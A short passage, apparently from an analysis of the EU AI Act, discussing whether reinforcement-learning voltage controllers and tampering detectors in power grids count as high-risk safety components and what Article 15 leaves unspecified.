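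Whether an RL voltage controller counts as a safety component is less clear. The recitals of the Act as adopted in 2024 describe safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. An RL agent that disconnects load to prevent damage, like Maiti and Dey's, seems to fit that description better than one that adjusts taps every hour. The recitals also exclude components used solely for cybersecurity, so a tampering detector would probably not be high-risk by itself.

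Even for a high-risk controller, Article 15 does not specify a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or a kind of monitor. A supplier might try to comply by training the policy against simulated attacks, without checking its inputs during operation.
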